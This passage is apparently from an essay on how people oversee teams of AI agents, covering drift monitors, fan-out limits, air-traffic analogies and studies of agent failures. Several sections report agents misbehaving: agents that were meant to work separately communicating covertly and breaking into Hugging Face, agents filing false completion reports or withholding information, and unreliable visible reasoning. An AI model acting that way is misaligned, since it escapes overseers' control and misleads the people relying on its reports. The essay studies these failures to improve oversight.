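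The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common drift is. If only 2 of the 1,000 pieces had drifted, fewer than 4% of alarms at the sensitive setting would be real. A larger share of the alarms from the small model that Nguyen and colleagues tested on records of agents' actions would be false in a team where harmful actions were rarer than in those records.

Repeated checks help if the monitor's mistakes are independent. At the strict setting, the chance of missing the same drift three times in a row would then be 0.3³, or 2.7%. But a monitor often repeats the same mistake. The attacker sees a helicopter flying ahead every time it looks at the scout. A different kind of check, such as asking the scout whether it has seen the way-point, would help more than looking again.

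### When a change of plan is justified

Suppose the vehicle turns off the road and B follows it, which is correct if the goal is to map the vehicle's path. B's progress no longer matches its predictions, and its behaviour no longer fits the plan its teammates expect. A monitor could reasonably raise an alarm, and one with the power to correct B might send it back to the road the vehicle has left.

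*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by defining drift against a set of acceptable ways to do a task. For example, an agent may read two documents in either order, or use different tools to reach the same result. Drift begins at the first step from which the agent's actions no longer fit any acceptable way of finishing. Under this definition, B hasn't drifted if the set includes following the vehicle off the road.

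Nobody can list every acceptable way to do a complex task in advance, but a supervisor could check what agents have achieved at certain points and leave the steps between them open. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses such milestones to compare repeated runs of the same team. A milestone might be that the team has worked out how a database is organised, whichever agent or tool it used. This avoids many false alarms about harmless differences, but it may miss an agent that reaches the right result by breaking a limit, so the monitor also has to check limits throughout.

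An agent that changes its plan should also record the reason and the evidence when it makes the change. B could report the signals that show the vehicle leaving the road, and the supervisor could check them against another station's readings. An explanation written after an alarm is weaker evidence, because by then the agent knows what it has to justify.

If the supervisor accepts the change, it should become part of the intended plan, or the monitor will keep reporting it. The monitor should still compare the work with the original goal from time to time, because a supervisor might approve ten small changes, each sensible given the one before, and end up with a plan that no longer serves that goal.

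How urgently the supervisor must decide depends on what the agent has done since it left the plan. El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish reading from writing, where writing means any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If the agent has only read, their system can return it to an earlier point. If something it read caused the drift, such as a document containing false instructions, the agent also needs a warning, or it may drift again. Once the agent has written anything, resetting its memory doesn't undo the effect, and the system refers the case to a person.

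The system relies on a separate detector to suggest where the drift began. It then works backwards through the agent's steps until it finds several acceptable ones in a row, since a single acceptable step may only be a pause in the drift. A supervisor who doesn't yet know whether a change is justified can let the agent keep reading but stop it from writing.

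## How many agents one person can oversee

An alarm is useful only if somebody has time to investigate it, and a supervisor with many agents may have several alarms waiting. Some people think one person can oversee only a small group, because the supervisor has to know what each agent is doing. Others think one person can direct a very large number if the agents coordinate among themselves and report only events that need a person's decision.

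Davenport (2026), who co-wrote an early book on AI agents, believes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that agents need a human in the loop to behave well, and that this is possible only with "perhaps fewer than ten". Above that number, he thinks, neither one person nor a group could keep track of everything the agents do, and he would outlaw large swarms. One example he gives is an OpenAI exercise in which 1,200 agents should have worked separately but found a way to communicate. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident supports his worry about large groups, but he gives no measurements to show that the limit is near ten.

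Davenport also mentions a Google DeepMind paper whose authors hope that agents will monitor one another but admit that nobody yet knows how. The best practical case for large teams comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which describes about 10,000 agents that together solved a famous mathematical problem in under four days. Part of the disagreement is about what a person has to oversee. Davenport wants somebody to follow each agent's actions, whereas OpenAI's researchers gave directions to whole groups.

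### The fan-out estimate

Research on robots offers a way to estimate how many agents a person can follow individually. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calculates fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best.

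fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 27 minutes and each check takes 3 minutes. While the first agent works alone, the supervisor can check nine others, which makes ten agents in all. But ten checks fill the whole 30-minute cycle, so a single unexpected problem makes every later check late.

These figures roughly match Davenport's limit, but other plausible figures don't. If an agent could work alone for eight hours and still needed only a 3-minute check, one person could oversee 161 agents. But an agent that has worked for eight hours has usually produced more to check, and if the check took an hour, the limit would be nine. More capable agents therefore increase fan-out only if the time they can work alone grows faster than the time a person needs to check their work.

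Neglect time also depends on the supervisor's standards, because a supervisor who tolerates only small errors has to return sooner. It depends on the type of instruction too. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. Thirty seconds after a student turned away, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity. Robots that students steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, had stopped or nearly stopped making progress.

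In a mixed team, each agent's neglect time has to be long enough for the supervisor to check all the others. Suppose two agents can each work alone for 27 minutes, but a third, which is changing a live database, can work alone for only 5. If each check takes 3 minutes, checking the other two takes 6. The supervisor then returns to the third agent a minute late, so one agent's risky work makes even a team of three too large for one person to oversee.

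### How many robots people kept working

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, measured fan-out with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could be expected to use, and the researchers counted how many were making progress at once. Groups of eight people raced for prizes, because earlier volunteers had often made little effort.

The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a second type bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a way around those it could sense. The table shows the average number of robots at work. The last column shows the averages when people used a smaller screen and had to scroll around the maze.

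| Type of robot | Dense obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Dense obstacles, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off them | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans around them | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The limit depends on the agents, the task and the display as well as the person. It also depends on speed, because a faster agent reaches its next difficulty sooner. When the researchers tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

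Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by placing a robot at random and timing how long it ran before it reached its goal or got stuck. This overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. People often redirected a robot when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave it short journeys because they didn't trust it with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) presents a new model that separates how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. In its tests, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. The more a person misjudges how long a robot can work alone, the further the team falls below its potential. A developer's figure for how long an agent can work unaided should therefore be treated as an upper limit until the supervisor has learned when to trust the agent.

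Interaction time isn't constant either. It includes deciding which robot needs attention and recalling what it was doing, and Olsen and Wood expected both to take longer as the team grows. Their measure also doesn't capture how well people understood what the robots were doing, so a person could keep nine robots moving without being able to explain why one of them had turned left.

### Agents that depend on one another

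The estimate assumes that robots are independent, which Crandall and colleagues define as no robot being able to do another's job and no robot's performance depending on another's. They tested what happens when this is only partly true, using a task in which one person collects nine targets with three robots and any robot can collect any target. They first measured how well people controlled individual robots and used the results to predict how long the task would take. Another 24 people then did the task.

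In simple mazes, the predictions were close. In complex mazes with less capable robots, people finished much faster than predicted. They spread the robots over the maze, waited for a target to appear near one of them, and ignored robots with no target nearby. The formula did not account for the fact that one robot could substitute for another.

Dependence between agents can also reduce the number a person can oversee. Suppose the agent that can work alone for 27 minutes joins a team in which three others start using its results within 12 minutes. The supervisor now has to catch its mistakes before then, so the agent's neglect time falls to 12 minutes. The check also grows to 6 minutes, because the supervisor needs a minute to see how each of the three is using the results. Fan-out falls from 10 to 3, though the agent is no less capable.

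Agents that exchange tentative results may catch one another's mistakes before any person looks, so the supervisor could leave each of them alone for longer. People who favour large teams rely on this effect. The fan-out formula doesn't include it, and measurements of one agent working alone can't show how large it is.

False alarms use up attention too. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the usual estimate leaves them out and assumes that the operator handles robots one at a time. Suppose each agent raises one false alarm between checks and the supervisor needs a minute to dismiss it. Each agent then takes 4 minutes of attention instead of 3, and the limit falls from ten agents to seven.

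Crandall (2010) describes the same problem of dividing attention among semi-automated software agents. A developer could estimate a limit for coding agents by timing each check, including the time needed to recall what the agent was doing, and recording how long a mistake can go unnoticed before it becomes hard to fix. The developer should take these measurements while the whole team of agents is running. In the OpenAI exercise that Davenport describes, a limit calculated for separate agents would have been wrong as soon as the agents began to communicate.

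### Permission and exception in air traffic

A supervisor can save time by not checking agents at fixed intervals. Control by permission requires an agent to ask before it changes the plan. Management by exception lets the agent go ahead, and the supervisor intervenes only when something needs attention. US air traffic managers used both methods in the 1990s. Smith, Billings and colleagues examined the results for NASA in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (1999).

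The local planners were airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Traffic managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw overall traffic flow. Originally, they simply told an airline which route a flight could use. The managers didn't know which routes suited the airline's business, and had little reason to ask.

In 1992, the FAA began to let airlines request alternative routes. A specialist at its national command centre checked each request with the regional centres involved, then approved or refused it. In one year, the FAA approved 75% of one airline's 15,279 requests, saving an estimated 13.4 million pounds of fuel. Airline dispatchers and FAA traffic managers also learned from each other. The dispatchers found out which routes were workable at which times of day, and the FAA began to approve some routine requests automatically.

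The arrangement needed extra staff, and airlines thought that the FAA refused too many requests. The airline in this example made about 42 requests a day. If each had taken ten minutes to decide, one person would have needed about seven hours a day to handle them. A supervisor whose agents often change their plans would have the same difficulty.

From 1995, a programme let airlines file the routes they preferred, within certain limits. Traffic managers watched for problems such as severe weather and could suspend it in part of the country. Controllers could still reroute aircraft in flight. Dispatchers now had to anticipate traffic bottlenecks, which had been the traffic managers' job, but nobody gave them the information to do it. One dispatcher compared the task to "shooting ducks in the dark", and another complained that nobody was learning from the results.

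Smith and colleagues studied five months of one airline's flights under this arrangement. They treated departures with the same route, scheduled time and aircraft type as one regular flight, and looked at the 267 regular flights with at least 20 departures. Of these, 94 (35%) routinely burned more fuel than predicted. For about a fifth of the 94, the extra fuel exceeded the expected saving. A flight from Dallas to Orange County, California, should have saved 759 pounds of fuel but burned 1,013 more than predicted, a net loss of 254 pounds.

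The airline's predictions may have been inaccurate for some flights, but a closer study of the Los Angeles to Dallas route found a clear cause. Dispatchers chose a northern route to save fuel. Around noon, too many aircraft approached Dallas from that direction, so controllers sent some of them back to the longer southern route after take-off. Controllers rerouted between 33% and 39% of the observed departures of the two flights that arrived in the noon rush. On average, the rerouted flights used slightly more fuel than if they had taken the FAA's preferred route from the start.

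Smith, McCoy and colleagues (1996) describe similar trouble near Chicago in *Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management*. An airline's preferred route from southern Florida to Minneapolis crossed the paths of aircraft leaving O'Hare airport. Controllers couldn't handle the complex crossing traffic, so they refused the route or sent aircraft around the area.

Management by exception still saved fuel overall, and neither the FAA nor the airlines wanted to return to individual approval for routine flights. Smith and colleagues instead recommended giving dispatchers more of what the traffic managers knew, and they didn't think this always had to happen in real time. One airline filed the same route for a regular flight from Chicago to Atlanta 21 times in a month. Those flights burned an average of 20% more fuel than the uncorrected estimate, and 43% had to circle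 before landing. A review at the end of the month could reveal this pattern without interrupting anyone during a flight.

A supervisor could likewise require permission for changes at first, then automatically allow the kinds that have repeatedly proved harmless. The agents would still need to know about the shared limits they might run into. An agent that chooses when to run a large test, for example, should be able to see when other agents plan to use the same machines.

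Some decisions have to stay central even when local planners are well informed. If bad weather reduces the number of aircraft that can land, the airlines can't all have the slots they want. The FAA sets the limit and each airline decides which of its own flights will use its slots. Similarly, a supervisor can give each group of agents a fixed share of a computing budget and let the group decide how to use it.

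### A change the dispatcher never heard about

Management by exception fails if nobody reports the exception. Smith and colleagues describe a Boeing 727 flying from Dallas to Miami with thunderstorms across southern Florida. The dispatcher recommended a route down the east coast, ahead of the storms. The captain agreed, and air traffic control approved the change. But controllers in the next stretch of airspace had too much traffic to accept the aircraft and sent it back to its original route down the west coast.

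The crew didn't tell the dispatcher, who had about 30 other flights and believed he had solved this flight's problem. By the time they contacted him, storms had closed Miami and the aircraft was circling, low on fuel. Every other airport it could use was either closed by storms or on the far side of them. The crew had to fly through the line of thunderstorms and met very heavy turbulence, but nobody was seriously injured.

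The dispatcher was watching for anything new, but the weather developed as he had predicted, so nothing drew his attention back to the flight. The crew had the authority to accept the new route but lacked the weather overview that would have shown how dangerous the route was. An agent can have the same trouble deciding what to report, because it may need the supervisor's information to recognise that a change is serious.

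Smith and colleagues consider giving crews the weather information and having software alert the dispatcher when a flight's route changes significantly. Both would probably have helped here, but crews with their own weather display might consult dispatchers less often, and dispatchers might stop checking flights for which the software had raised no alert. The software may also miss crews that should have changed course but didn't.

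A supervisor can reduce this danger by keeping each decision open until somebody confirms that the agents have carried it out. If the dispatcher had expected a message once the aircraft reached the east coast, he would have known to look again when none came.

### What to show the supervisor

The dispatcher needed to know that one flight had left the agreed route and that the storms would soon cut it off. He didn't need to see the position of all 30 flights all the time. A useful summary describes what changed and how the change affects the approved plan.

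In the ten-station hierarchy that Durfee and Lesser tested in 1991, the coordinators passed every detail of the plans they received up to the next layer, which Durfee and Lesser saw as a limitation. A program at the top might cope with that much detail for ten stations, but a person overseeing a hundred agents would have little time to do anything except read plans.

Software for human planners provides a better model. *Coordinating Planning Activity and Information Flow in a Distributed Planning System* (desJardins and Wolverton, 1999) describes DSIPE, which the research institute SRI built for groups of people who plan different parts of one operation. DSIPE gives each planner a local view of the global plan that shows how other people's parts affect the planner's own decisions. These views are consistent with one another. The software also identifies information that another planner may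 need, shares it automatically, and merges the parts into a complete plan. SRI demonstrated it to planners from the US Navy and Marine Corps.

In the four-station network, this kind of view would show B when A expects to finish their shared strip and when C needs B's track, but not the order in which A tests its candidate tracks. The supervisor needs a different view, organised around the intended plan. If A postpones the shared strip to investigate a possible second vehicle, the supervisor should see that the finished map will be 10 time units late, that A's new signals caused the delay, and that every part of the road still has a station covering it. If the map is urgent, the view should also show how much time the supervisor has to overrule A and what will happen if the supervisor doesn't respond.

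The view should also distinguish parts of the plan that are on schedule from parts nobody has reported on, and link each change to the evidence the agent recorded for it.

Because agents' summaries can omit mistakes, the supervisor should also read some randomly chosen work in full. If 5% of pieces contain a serious problem that the summaries omit, reading 20 pieces gives a 64% chance of finding at least one such problem (1 − 0.95²⁰). This is far less work than reading everything, and the agents can't predict which pieces the supervisor will read.

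### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The agents in OpenAI's run worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI began work on several famous problems on September 1, 2026. Its researchers divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate, and gave the groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the solution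 to the related problem. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run.

The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. A group that received this kind of guidance found the solution about 88 hours after the researchers launched the first agents. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in a form that the program Lean could check.

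People chose the problems, divided the agents among them, and decided when to change direction and what to share between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone following individual agents, and one person could not have followed them all. Spending three minutes on each of 10,000 agents would take 500 hours. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, more than eight a second. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 7,500 hours to read them.

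This is strong evidence that a few people's decisions can usefully direct a very large team, but the result was unusually easy to check because it was mathematical. Lean can check a finished proof no matter how many agents worked on it or how many of their ideas were wrong. Researchers could also give competing groups opposite goals, since a failed attempt wasted only computing time. A team that manages a company's accounts has no equivalent check, and a wrong payment can do harm before anyone examines the final result.

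A correct proof also doesn't show whether the agents kept to their limits while finding it. OpenAI says it used its usual strict safeguards, including monitoring and isolation, but doesn't explain what the monitors looked for or how often a person reviewed what they found. Davenport writes that the company couldn't rule out that its agents had accessed another researcher's data. In its own, narrower account, OpenAI says that neither its agents nor its researchers saw the work of two mathematicians studying a related problem, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. Lean couldn't have settled that question, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

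## Whether the early findings hold for language-model agents

Most teams can't check their results as rigorously as OpenAI checked its proof, so their supervisors depend more on the coordination and monitoring methods that early researchers developed. But those researchers wrote their agents' rules in code and could count on the agents to follow them. A language-model agent may misread a rule or lose track of it.

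### The dispute over reusing old methods

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that the builders of language-model teams risk repeating earlier research. Researchers have studied what these builders call "agentic AI" since the 1990s, under the names "intelligent agents" and "multi-agent systems", and many of its problems are familiar. For example, some language-model agents get stuck in loops, asking one another questions, and Botti thinks existing work on coordination could help explain this. He recommends reusing old methods of task allocation, voting and negotiation, as well as agent designs with explicit commitments like those Jennings describes.

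Botti also grants that a language model can break down an instruction that nobody foresaw, while older agents with explicit commitments could only choose from a fixed library of plans. He argues from the similarity of the concepts and doesn't test whether the old methods improve a modern team.

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) keep some classical ideas, such as specifying who may send messages to whom and who decides what. But they argue that language-model agents break assumptions behind the classical theories. An agent can act differently when given the same input. Messages are ordinary text, which only approximately follows the format the receiver expects. A message's meaning can also drift as agents pass it along, without an obvious error at any step.

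These positions are compatible because an old problem can return in a system where the old solution no longer works. Each solution has to be judged by its assumptions.

### Shared goals and honest reports

Contract-net bids, GPGP commitments and joint intentions all depend on agents that report truthfully and want the team to succeed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a team under one supervisor, the agents worked for separate people or organisations, each with private files, but their interests were aligned in 374 of the 488 scenarios.

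False reports occurred both with and without a conflict of interest. In a contract negotiation, one specialist reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no record of the approval. In a legal task, where the agents were supposed to cooperate, the lead wrote that nobody had provided an expert's report, although another agent had it and the lead had never asked for it. A reader could not tell from the messages whether such a statement was a mistake or a lie, so the researchers had to compare it with logs of what the agents had done.

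The findings on shared goals are more encouraging. No model in the study's simulated markets colluded unless its prompt suggested it, and most of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to their goal until they were given the history of an agent that had drifted from its own. Shekkizhar and colleagues also caution that their study identifies kinds of failure but doesn't measure how common each is.

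Requiring agents to tell teammates when a goal is finished or impossible is still useful, but a supervisor should require evidence with the report, such as the approval record. An agent's account of its own thinking is weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do.

### Estimates of how long work will take

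Partial global planning and GPGP depend on agents being able to predict roughly when they will finish. Measurements of how well language-model agents do this are hard to find, because researchers usually record scores, messages and tokens instead.

Language-model agents still need estimates of when their teammates will finish. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely submitted their final result before teammates had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. With current message systems, a lead can't tell whether a teammate is still working or stuck. An expected finishing time from the teammate would have given the lead some basis for deciding how long to wait.

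A supervisor could have agents estimate how long each step will take before they start it, then compare the estimates with the actual times. If 90% of steps finish within twice the estimate, agents that promise to finish within double their estimates will keep 90% of those promises. But if five such promises depend on one another and the delays are independent, the agents will keep all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

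Until these records exist, relying on the order of tasks is safer than relying on their timing. An "enables" link in TÆMS applies whether the first task takes one minute or twenty, as long as the first agent announces when it has finished.

### Messages with agreed meanings

In the contract net, an announcement had fixed parts that every agent interpreted the same way. Researchers in the 1990s went further with agent communication languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL. Botti explains that these languages distinguished between a message's format, the shared definitions of its terms, and what the sender was doing, such as asking or informing. He expects language-model teams to need something similar as they become more complex.

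Some evidence supports him. In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents that delegated work often dropped or changed its conditions, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. Some of the agents that succeeded compared their records line by line before filing them. However, the content of the messages mattered more than how they were sent, since replacing a standard message protocol with a direct relay made no systematic difference to the results.

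A supervisor would therefore gain most from fixed fields for important conditions. Suppose the supervisor approves a laptop purchase of up to £800, and the first agent asks a second to "find a good laptop for the new designer". The request sounds reasonable but omits the limit. If every purchase request has a field for the limit, ordinary software can check that the second agent received the same figure. Terms also need agreed definitions, because one agent may call a program "finished" when it has written the code, and another only when it has tested it.

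### Classical algorithms as instructions

Early methods also assumed that a program given the same rules and data would do the same thing each time. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model may respond differently to the same prompt. Telling the model a new fact also has no permanent effect, because the model can use the fact only while it is in the context. A commitment that exists only in a conversation may therefore be lost when the conversation ends.

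Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tested whether language-model agents coordinate better when they receive instructions from a classical algorithm. Sixteen agents, each able to message only its neighbours in a network, had to solve a problem together:

- In colouring, each agent chooses a colour that none of its neighbours has, as sensing stations might choose separate radio channels.
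- In matching, agents pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain.
- In covering, agents volunteer until every link has a volunteer at one end or the other, with no unnecessary volunteers.

A simple algorithm solves all three. Each agent has a priority and waits for its higher-priority neighbours to decide before committing. The researchers gave the agents different parts of this algorithm, some in plain language and some in pseudocode, an outline written like a program. The table shows the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the three models they tested. Lower scores are better. A run with three violations scores 2.3, which is ln(1 + 3²).

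| What the agents received | Colouring | Matching | Covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Helper steps, described in words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.21 |
| Helper steps in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 |
| Main procedure in pseudocode | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.34 |
| Whole algorithm in pseudocode | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.48 |
| Ordinary program, no language model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Describing the helper steps in words reduced the average error on all three problems, while the whole algorithm increased it on two. The researchers used only 15 networks, so the small gains in matching and covering could be due to chance. The reduction in colouring errors and the increase in matching errors from the whole algorithm are much larger.

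The results were mixed on harder versions, where the agents needed the best solution for the entire network. With a different algorithm, which searches by trial and backtracking, giving agents the full pseudocode cut the error in covering from 2.90 to 1.54, but describing the algorithm in words raised it to 4.23. Some Gemini teams beat the ordinary program, which ran out of communication rounds before finishing its search.

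An agent that nearly always follows an algorithm may still be too unreliable. If 16 agents each make one decision per round for seven rounds, and each decision has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of a run without a mistake is about 10% (0.98¹¹²). All three models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one may follow the full pseudocode much better. It would still have no advantage over the ordinary program on the three simple problems, which the program solved every time.

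When a coordination problem is well defined, the team should run the classical algorithm as code. An ordinary scheduler can decide which agent uses a test machine next, while a language model works out what the user wants tested. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise see the two approaches as complementary. Classical methods offer guarantees when designers can model the situation and state clear objectives, and language models help when designers can't.

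### Agents that share one model's errors

Agents that exchange tentative results can't catch errors they all share, and such errors are more likely when the agents use the same model and read the same documents.

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous answer is very reliable. If they always make the same errors, they are unanimous every time and still wrong 20% of the time.

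Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organising agents that had the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and information. Without web search, the agents forecast 100 yes-or-no events from the betting site Polymarket. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% would give a score of 0.25.

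| Organisation | Brier score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three stages | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Three separate forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Coordinator with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 |
| Revision until agents agree | 0.181 | 15,113 |

Polymarket's own prices scored 0.152, so no team beat the market. The two lowest-ranked teams were those whose agents revised their forecasts after seeing one another's. On a question about the price of oil, the separate agents gave an average probability of 58% to an event that did happen, while the debating agents ended at 12% and the agents that had to agree ended at 15%. This resembles the distraction in distributed Hearsay-II, except that here the agents had no separate evidence with which to correct one another. The oil question is also an extreme example, taken from the questions on which the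 five teams disagreed most.

None of the differences between the five teams was statistically significant. The researchers estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm that forcing agreement does harm. They had also predicted how each team would go wrong, and count three of the five predictions as correct, though one was only partly right. They expected the coordinator to make its team's probabilities more trustworthy, so that events the team rated at 70% would happen about 70% of the time. The coordinator's team did second worst on this measure. A supervisor can't yet reliably predict a team's typical errors from its structure.

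The experiment is consistent with the early results, since Lesser's agents had different sensor data. It suggests that a supervisor should count agreement as strong support only when the agents relied on different evidence. Using different models may also help, although models trained on similar text could still share errors.

### The cost of reading

Communication is no longer scarce, but agents still have to read what they receive. In the forecasting experiment, the chain used more than three times as many tokens as the separate agents because each stage received the work of earlier ones. Most of the tokens were text that agents read, not text they wrote. Tambe's rule for when to send a message therefore still makes sense, as long as the time and context that every recipient uses to read the message count against sending it.

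Language-model agents can also communicate too little, even when sending messages takes little effort. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents with a complete directory of their teammates often contacted none of them. Whether they contacted anyone depended mostly on whether the task explicitly named the documents that others held. Liu and colleagues' agents also sometimes answered before hearing from enough of the team. GPGP had a mechanism for telling teammates about related tasks, whereas a supervisor of language-model agents may have to state in the instructions who has what and when to ask.

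### Old and new kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular systems for building language-model teams, which failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 types. Several have close counterparts in the early research:

| Type of failure in 2025 | Share of failures | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
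| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Hearsay-II agents distracted by a neighbour's wrong result |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | A helicopter commander who flew home without the company |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Agents too sceptical of received results |
| Withholding information | 0.8% | A pilot who destroyed a vehicle but told nobody |

Other types of failure have no obvious counterpart. Agents disobeyed the task's explicit requirements in 11.8% of the recorded failures and went ahead without clarifying something unclear in 6.8%. A station on the vehicle-monitoring testbed could build a false track, but its instructions were part of its program, so it couldn't misread them.

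The exact percentages deserve little weight because they describe models from 2024 and 2025, and *Maat* (2026) notes that they changed between versions of the catalogue. Cemri and colleagues tried to repair some of the teams, and two of their fixes raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%. They concluded that standard message formats alone would not be enough, which agrees with the later finding about message protocols.

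How often a failure occurs doesn't show how much harm it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same catalogue to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. The largest difference was in incorrect verification, where an agent checks a wrong result and accepts it. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Some successful runs included this failure, so a team can sometimes recover from a bad check.

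Agents often don't check each other's claims. In their 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation. Even an agent that noticed a contradiction might not act on it. One shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim about restocking in 18 days conflicted with a warehouse list showing units available, but it still gave up the purchase.

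The 2026 runs differed seriously from the early systems in how agents' results were checked. Distributed Hearsay-II agents compared incoming results with their own data because their program required it. In the 2026 runs, agents' claims got a real check only when the surrounding software imposed one, for example by automatically comparing two results and rejecting a mismatch. A supervisor who wants language-model agents to correct one another has to build the comparison into the work.

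*Maat* proposes fixed checks of this kind each time one agent hands work to another. Software can confirm that a report has every required field, which helps catch withheld information, or that a customer's name is the same before and after the handoff. But a report can pass these checks and still be false. To catch that, an agent or a program has to reopen the original source.
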